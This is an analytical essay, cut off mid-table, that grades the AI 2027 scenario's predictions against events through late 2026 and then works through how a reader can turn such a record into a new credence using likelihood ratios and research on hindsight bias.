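In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each prediction they could quantify, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. The growth took about three times as long as predicted, so the multiplier is roughly a third. If a measure hasn't reached its target yet, we can compare how far it moved with how far it was predicted to move. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%,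 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then combined 15 such predictions into one figure. They averaged within each category and then across categories, and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew nearly on schedule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, in four categories, had 0.55. The average over predictions is then

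(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76

while the average over the five categories is

(1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the second method because they were mostly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI, and they could observe capability directly. Their reasoning seems right, and the method also gave their scenario the lower score. But no average can distinguish a world where everything is a little late from one where the datacenters are on time but AI has barely begun to speed up research. Their grades for 2025 looked more like the second world.

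Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the multiplier to shift the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for that they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

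### The numbers for 2025

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI can do | A steeply rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace, depending on the curve |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
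| Speed-up of AI research | A growing boost from AI | Far behind |

AI 2027's benchmark prediction was clearly too high. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, still below what AI 2027 predicted for the middle of the year. Participants in the AI Digest forecasting survey were also too optimistic.

The coding-task result depends on whether progress is compared with the scenario team's chart, which contained an error, or with their model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The chart, shared in April 2025, predicted how this "time horizon" would grow. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the chart predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model, among those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo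 said that their newer model would have given a figure between these two.

0.66 is the right figure for judging what the team told the public, because readers saw that curve. The other figure is more relevant to whether the team's model was sound, but the team picked out the central trajectory after much of the data had come in, so a critic could fairly refuse to count that figure as a success.

AI 2027 predicted training runs that used more computing power than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run, but they were very uncertain because companies disclose so little.

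The speed-up of AI research fell furthest behind. AI 2027's forecasters scored it at 17% of what they had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the story, so the scenario started at a level that AI companies took most of a year to reach.

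Experiments on programmers suggest the same. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported a later experiment in which some of the same developers took about 18% less time with AI, although the plausible range was from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less time. METR thought the true benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

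### Grading the prose

The scenario consists mostly of descriptions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace. For the chapter on clumsy agents, they pointed to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. OpenAI released it in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but it struggled to find users. They thought they had been right that coding agents would work more independently, but wrong that people would instruct them mainly through workplace chat programs such as Slack.

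They also recorded some errors and doubtful cases. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months, but the real leader was at most two months ahead. The scenario also predicted that chatbots would have no more outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. When xAI's Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", they couldn't decide whether this contradicted the prediction, because users had partly prompted it. They admitted that it had been easy to predict that companies would train models on a written specification of good behaviour, because companies already did so when the scenario came out.

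These grades seem candid, but the graders also made the predictions, chose which ones to quantify and decided what the vaguer sentences meant. They cited the rapid growth of Anthropic's Claude Code, which was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, as a sign that coding agents were beginning to transform programming. A less sympathetic grader could have asked what fraction of programmers used it, and the scenario gives no threshold for deciding whether that transformation had begun.

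Changes in method make the later grades harder to compare. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note with a preliminary estimate that AI was progressing at about 75% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging, but it had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. Removing them makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it also means that the SWE-bench miss no longer lowers the average. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

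AI 2027's biggest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey chosen to track this showed no increase. AI seemed much more prominent to the forecasters than it had a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters have little reason to question a measure when it supports their predictions.

The team thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. In "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting more chips a high priority. As far as the team could tell, none of this had happened by August. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was closer. The measured gap is about seven months in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on the project's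 own site, and four months in a forum copy. The scenario also has OpenBrain well protected against criminal hackers by this point. The team didn't think this was true of Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither was secure against its own current AI agents.

### Checks by other people

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, was one of the first outside assessments. The writer found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and so put reality about a month behind the scenario. If five months of the scenario took six, progress ran at 5/6, or 83%, of the predicted pace, well above the 65% that the scenario's own team later settled on. The writer acknowledged that these had been the easiest predictions to verify. The result also depends on leaving out the scenario's numerical footnotes, which include a SWE-bench prediction that was nowhere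 near coming true by September.

In April 2026, someone who works on AI transformation in Hamburg posted a much larger check, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*. It divides the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each a page with evidence for and against it.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
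| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's author counted the first three rows together, for 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. A supporter could accurately quote 87% from this table, and a critic 26%. Predictions marked "on track" could also still fail.

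Most predictions about raw capability were behind schedule, while several about security and government were ahead. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. The tracker's author concluded that the risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. But finding those flaws is itself a capability, so the scenario may instead have misjudged which abilities would come first.

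This check is only partly independent. AI agents gather evidence each week and the tracker's author approves every change of status, but the author calibrates the verdicts against outside references, including the AI Futures Project's own grades. The author was also struck by the scenario on first reading and hoped the tracker would create a sense of urgency.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared *AI 2027* with other forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically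 took six to 18 months.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September.

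Todd ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but took the 70–90% figure from its own team. The revenue comparison is more independent. The scenario underestimated revenue, even though many people regard it as the most extreme forecast around. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

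The strongest evidence that the scenario was much too fast comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), in which the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with data on AI's performance on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than a hundred times higher than these figures, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the curve from June to October.

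Naam's comparison doesn't quite show that the forecast was wrong, because the team was predicting performance on METR's tests and had warned that real work could be very different. Expert staff may also finish a task up to ten times faster than the programmers whose times METR used, but that still leaves at least a tenfold gap. Under steady exponential growth, even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which might take a few years. But if the real-world figure keeps growing more slowly than the test scores, the gap will widen, and the test scores will have been a poor guide to when AI can do research unaided.

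### Is AI already accelerating AI research?

The most direct test so far of the scenario's central claim covers only one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI and stressed that this figure was also very uncertain.

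The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the speedup.

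In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate of 2 isn't directly comparable, because it covers all improvement in capability, including the part that comes from more computing power. Suppose that algorithms and computing power had each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If computing power kept contributing at its old rate, doubling the total would require algorithmic progress to triple:

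0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would make algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast. That would put Anthropic close to the scenario's January 2027 level a few months early. The same calculation gives about 1.5 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, which matches the scenario's level for early 2026, and 4.2 with METR's upper figure of 3. Under METR's range, Anthropic could therefore be anywhere from well behind the scenario to well ahead of it.

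Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

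Infobae reported that METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

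According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and developers' own estimates had proved unreliable in its earlier experiments. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa had calculated in July that coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

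METR's interviews also showed that AI was still mostly assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions were rare, although METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more. The feedback loop in the scenario appears to have begun at one company, but its strength is uncertain, and the assessment doesn't show that it will continue after people stop choosing the experiments.

### Later, then earlier again

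The AI 2027 team changed its forecasts several times over the same period. Those forecasts cover three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research as a whole. The most demanding milestone is AGI, which the team defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

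| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Model's central date May 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median end of 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| February 2026 | Automated Coder | Median 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (whole team) |
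| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) |

The shift to later dates attracted the most attention. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and that it was not coming in Donald Trump's second term. A month later, the AI 2027 team published a new model. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki) reported its central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and took the change as a sign of realism about power, chips and construction.

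The forecasts started moving back toward earlier dates in April 2026, when Kokotajlo changed his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues cited faster growth in the time horizons METR measures, according to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*.

In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added a simple method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

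log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings

or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the answer is November 2027. With an uplift of 4 today and the original doubling time, it's about September 2027.

Neither number is easy to measure. The team calculated its fastest doubling time from Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure was a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the change of sample or method could explain part of the rise. The team thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their uplift, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the overestimate had been growing significantly. Kokotajlo still chose a longer doubling time, partly because two researchers he respects, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, felt it was longer.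 He was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The team admitted that it might have subconsciously biased its parameters towards its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results first.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, in the AI Futures Project's post *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi, the team calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance that progress would speed up as much as it had.

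Only three months earlier, the speed-up of research had been one of the items furthest behind the scenario. AI did improve in those months, but much of such a large reversal must come from METR's access to data the team hadn't seen before. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about both grades. thezvi thinks the move was in the right direction but that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

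Marcus was right that the authors had moved their dates later, but his announcement that they had given up on the scenario happening this decade now looks premature. Their latest change is also only a forecast, so it doesn't make *AI 2027* correct.

### What is not yet due

Nearly all the predictions that made the scenario famous are for dates still to come. A few predictions for the end of 2026, such as AI taking some jobs and a 30% rise in the stock market, still had a few weeks left in early December. AI 2027 predicts the threefold research speed-up for January 2027 and the superhuman coder for March. In Astral Codex Ten's outline, published at the launch, the US government starts turning AI companies into something like defence contractors in early 2027, and China steals the leading American model at around the same time. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence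 by early 2028, before the two endings.

Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to tell with high confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. That guess has held up despite METR's assessment.

A deliberate slowdown could also complicate the grading. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the leading labs to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump opposed it. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If the labs slow down, its newer forecasts for 2027 will go largely untested. The original scenario's dates had no such condition, so graders can still mark them as missed.

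## How can a reader turn such a record into a new credence?

Readers can't tell from a grade such as "75% of the predicted pace" how far to believe the worldview behind *AI 2027*. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo instead used the figure to estimate dates. He reasoned that AI would automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. This assumes that the scenario is right about the course of events and wrong only about how fast they happen. He does first check that events are roughly on track, but he relies on his own judgement and doesn't compare the scenario with a rival view.

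A reader who is unsure about the worldview itself can do the following:

1. Name the worldview and at least one rival.
2. Before the dates pass, write down a prior, and the probability of each predicted event under each view.
3. Group the predictions that share a cause.
4. Settle hits and misses by the same rules.
5. Multiply the likelihood ratios, then repeat the calculation with other plausible numbers.

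### Choosing a rival

The rival has to make predictions of its own, or no outcome can count against it. *My AI predictions for 2027* is a good choice because it makes about twenty claims about the end of 2027 and gives reasons for them. Its author, a programmer, argues that language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes the new connections behind good jokes and discoveries. The author attributes this to the models' design, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, the model writes a fragment of text, and then it starts again with little more than the text so far. The author therefore expects progress to level off until someone develops a different kind of model.

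Several of these claims directly contradict *AI 2027*. In March 2027 of the scenario, AI systems start thinking in "neuralese", which people can't read, but the sceptic expects them to still reason in text at the end of that year. The scenario has AI producing a video game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, while the sceptic says AI won't substantially speed up software projects. But the sceptic also expects AI to stay on task for much longer without supervision, and to beat many video games it hasn't seen before. Believers in *AI 2027* expect both of these too, so seeing them happen would tell us little about who is right.

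The list gives no probabilities, and the sceptic admits to "just guessing". A reader who uses the list as a rival forecast should probably assign about a 5% chance to each event it rules out, since even someone who shares the sceptic's outlook could be wrong about some of them.

### Why memory isn't good enough

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. They didn't tell the students that there would be a second questionnaire.

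After the trips, 119 of the students filled out the same form again. The researchers asked them to repeat their original probabilities or, if they couldn't remember, to give the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

About three quarters of participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The bias was weaker for events participants thought hadn't happened, with only 57% tending to remember giving lower probabilities than they had.

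As a result, the students remembered the spring as less surprising than it had been for them. By their own account of what happened, 10% of the events they had given no chance took place. Yet they remembered giving at least a 30% chance to almost every event that took place.

Making a forecast did little to protect them from the bias. Other students who had made no forecasts, and were asked afterwards what they would have predicted, were biased to much the same degree. A reader who only thinks about the probabilities in advance may therefore be no better off than one who doesn't, so readers have to keep a written record of their forecasts.

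Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, later replicated this effect with people who judged the same scenarios before and after learning the outcome. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's recalled expectations also moved towards what had happened, even though they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before.

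Hindsight can do a lot of damage to a likelihood ratio. For events that the students believed had happened, the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their answers was

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

with both in percent. Take a reader who gave an event a 60% chance under a worldview and 20% under its rival. If the reader's memory changed both numbers in this way, they would become 76% and 61%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2, and a hit would raise a 10% credence to 12% instead of 25%. This is only a rough illustration, because the students gave one overall probability for each event. But it suggests that hindsight makes bold predictions look timid, so readers will tend to learn too little from them.

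Knowing about the bias doesn't help much. In a chapter for intelligence analysts, the CIA (1999) described an experiment in which people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won thought the same account made it 57% likely. People who tried to answer as if they didn't know the result did little better, and so did people whom the researchers had specifically warned about the bias. The chapter recommends asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise, which may help. A reader who wrote nothing down in 2025 could ask whether they would have been surprised if AI revenue had merely doubled that year.

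Recording percentiles is better than recording a single yes-or-no guess, because people can later score the forecast against thresholds that nobody had thought of when it was made. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a forecast of the longest software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours and the 20th percentile about 15 hours, when the best model managed about five. That forecast implies an 80% chance of passing 15 hours and a 50% chance of passing 24.

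A bet can supply the probabilities that each side gave to an event. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor gave a crash about a 25% chance and the other about 4%. A reader who found them equally believable would start with 50% credence in the first bettor's outlook, and should raise it to 86% if there is a crash or lower it to 44% if there isn't. Neither result would be much evidence about an intelligence explosion, because both bettors expect AI to develop more gradually than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

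### Was the prediction bold at the time?

Someone without a record of their own can use other people's. Around the start of 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
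| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

*AI 2027* missed its SWE-bench prediction, but the typical respondent made a similar mistake. Respondents who expected AI to surpass workers at every task by 2030 made somewhat higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The miss is therefore weak evidence about which outlook is right.

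The revenue prediction was bolder. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company alone would be earning $18 billion a year by late 2025, more than the median respondent expected from three companies together. OpenAI exceeded that figure. The respondents erred partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculated that someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also had newer data, because they wrote a few months later than many of the respondents, so the comparison slightly overstates their forecasting skill.

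These respondents were not a representative sample of opinion. Half expected AI to surpass human workers at everything by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. If even they thought a prediction unlikely, it was probably bold. A sceptic may still have thought it unlikely if they expected it, so the reader needs another source for the sceptic's probability.

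Prediction markets can help with that. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) is a small market that uses play money. At one point its traders gave a 70% chance that the leading AI company would earn over $45 billion during 2026, and a 9% chance that China would nationalise its AI research. These are overall probabilities that mix all the traders' outlooks together, but a reader can separate them with an assumption or two. Suppose that the traders on average gave *AI 2027*'s worldview 20%, and that nationalisation had a 25% chance if it was right. That accounts for 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 of the 9 percentage points. The other 4 must come from the remaining 80%, so the probability under other views was

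0.04 / 0.80 = 5%

and a hit would have had a likelihood ratio of 5. If we give the revenue prediction a 90% chance under the worldview, the same calculation leaves 65% under other views, for a ratio of only 1.4. A revenue prediction that had been bold in April 2025 had a rather timid successor, because by then everyone had seen how fast sales were growing.

The exact question also matters. The traders gave a 48% chance that AI could do everything a computer science degree teaches, but the market's creator would count this as true only if there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. Someone who took the scenario's sentence more literally would have given it a higher probability.

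### Counting one cause once

Suppose three predictions come true, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 27, and a reader who starts at 10% credence moves to 75%. If all three reflect the same fact, the combined ratio is still 3, and the reader moves to 25%.

Most real cases are in between. Imagine that an AI company's revenue rises as predicted, then its valuation, and then its spending on datacenters. The revenue has a probability of 0.6 under the worldview and 0.2 under the rival. For the valuation, the reader should ask how likely it was under each view *given that revenue had already risen*. Perhaps the answers are 0.9 and 0.75, because investors on any view would pay more for such a company. With both of those known, the spending might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9. The combined ratio is

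3 × 1.2 × 1.06 ≈ 3.8

which takes the reader to 30%. The last two hits together added only five percentage points.

Predictions only have to be independent within each view. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* illustrates this with medical tests. A sick patient who gets a false negative will probably get another on the same kind of test, so a different kind of test is more useful than a repeat. Similarly, someone who didn't expect developers to be able to steer a model like GPT-4 should count that surprise once, not again for every paper about another steering technique. The post also warns that a person can remember many small gut reactions as one huge update without noticing they were all the same reaction.

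*AI 2027*'s seven graded predictions about computing power should therefore count as about one. The sceptic's four predictions for the end of 2027 should also count as about one. The sceptic expects that AI won't be meaningfully self-improving, won't have fully automated AI research, and won't outperform most AI researchers, and that people will still use "superintelligence" for something in the future. If AI doesn't outperform most researchers, the other three predictions are nearly certain to be right.

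### Settling hits and misses alike

A grader can guard against excuses by saying in advance what would change a grade. Edison (2026) did this in *Situational Awareness*, which grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay of the same name. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Two years later, Edison found that three of the predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open, and two were too early to judge.

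| Prediction | Grade in June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025/26 | On track | Wrong if, at the end of 2026, AI still can't do most entry-level tasks without a person cleaning up afterwards |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at their earlier pace | On track | Wrong if the next generation falls more than tenfold below the trend, or a major lab gives up on scaling |
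| Open-source AI fades | Wrong | Open again if it falls more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | Wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |

The conditions are most useful where they are most specific. When a reader argued that open-source models were too far behind to count as a clear miss, Edison could point to the 18-month threshold, and they could discuss whether it was the right one. The last condition is much weaker because nobody had yet defined "meaningful", and Edison asked readers to help do so before the deadline.

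The scorecard also shows that a count of hits depends on which predictions are included. Edison wrote that AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch, and that new models hadn't felt like the shocking leap he described, but left both out of the table. Including them might have changed the tally from three on track and one wrong to three on track and three wrong. The grades can't serve as likelihood ratios either, because a prediction gets the same "on track" whether everyone expected the event or only Aschenbrenner did.

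Readers should also decide beforehand how to handle grades that later change. OpenAI's valuation was well behind the scenario when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it, but valuations were about on trend again a few months later, according to a comment at Second Thoughts.

### A worked update

Maya starts with a 10% credence in *AI 2027*'s worldview and, for simplicity, gives the other 90% to the sceptic's. All the probabilities below are assumptions chosen after the results were known, so hindsight has probably affected them. Each is conditional on the rows above it, to avoid counting a shared cause twice.

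| Prediction | Result | Chance under *AI 2027*'s worldview | Chance under the sceptic's | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Miss | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | Hit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| China starts nationalising its AI research by mid-2026 | Miss | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 / 0.96 = 0.83 |
| AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Uncertain | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

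The sceptic expects AI to keep improving on tests and businesses to stay excited about it, so Maya doesn't give the first two events very low probabilities on that view. Her figures for China are slightly below those from the market, which allowed until the end of the year.

The last row needs another step, because nobody has observed the speed-up directly. Maya has only METR's assessment of Anthropic. She thinks an assessment that favourable had a 70% chance of appearing if the speed-up is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of seeing it was therefore

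0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 under the worldview

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.225 under the sceptic's view

which gives a ratio of 2. If she could be sure that the speed-up had happened, the ratio would be 10. Doubt about the result has removed most of the force of the boldest prediction in the table.

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 3.6, and Maya's credence rises from 10% to 28%.

Tom also starts at 10% and agrees with Maya about every result. But he thinks believers in the worldview should have been more confident about the benchmark, at 0.6, so the miss counts more against it. He thinks hype could have produced the revenue almost as easily as real progress, so he uses 0.4 and 0.3. Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, he thinks METR's assessment had a 50% chance of looking this favourable even if there was no such speed-up.

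| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark miss | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Revenue hit | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| China miss | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| METR's assessment | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Combined ratio | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Credence after starting at 1% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Credence after starting at 10% | 28% | 8% |
| Credence after starting at 50% | 78% | 43% |

After updating on the same record, Maya is nearly three times as confident as before, and Tom is slightly less confident. Both applied the rule correctly, and none of their inputs is absurd. Four predictions with ratios this close to 1 aren't enough to overcome ordinary differences in judgement.

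They can at least find out where they disagree. If Tom adopted Maya's revenue ratio and kept everything else, he would end at 13% or 14%. If he instead adopted her ratio for METR's assessment, he would end at 12%, and if he adopted only her ratio for the benchmark, at 11%. So they should first argue about whether a plateau in AI is compatible with such rapid sales, which is a much narrower question than whether *AI 2027* is plausible.

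### When the rival does badly

The sceptic's list included the prediction that by the end of 2027 AI still wouldn't generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. If that had a probability of 0.6 under *AI 2027*'s worldview and 0.05 under the sceptic's, the likelihood ratio is 12. This would raise Maya's credence from 28% to 83%, and Tom's from 8% to 50%.

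Those changes are so large mostly because Maya had only two views to choose from. The breakthrough is strong evidence against a plateau, but people who expect steady progress without an intelligence explosion could also have predicted it. Suppose Maya had begun with 10% on *AI 2027*'s worldview, 45% on steady progress and 45% on the sceptic's plateau. Under steady progress, she gives the benchmark a probability of 0.4, the revenue 0.4, China 0.08, the research speed-up 0.2 and the breakthrough 0.4. For each view, she multiplies the probabilities of what actually happened to get the probability of the whole record.

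| View | Prior | Chance of the whole record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s worldview | 10% | 0.065 | 34% |
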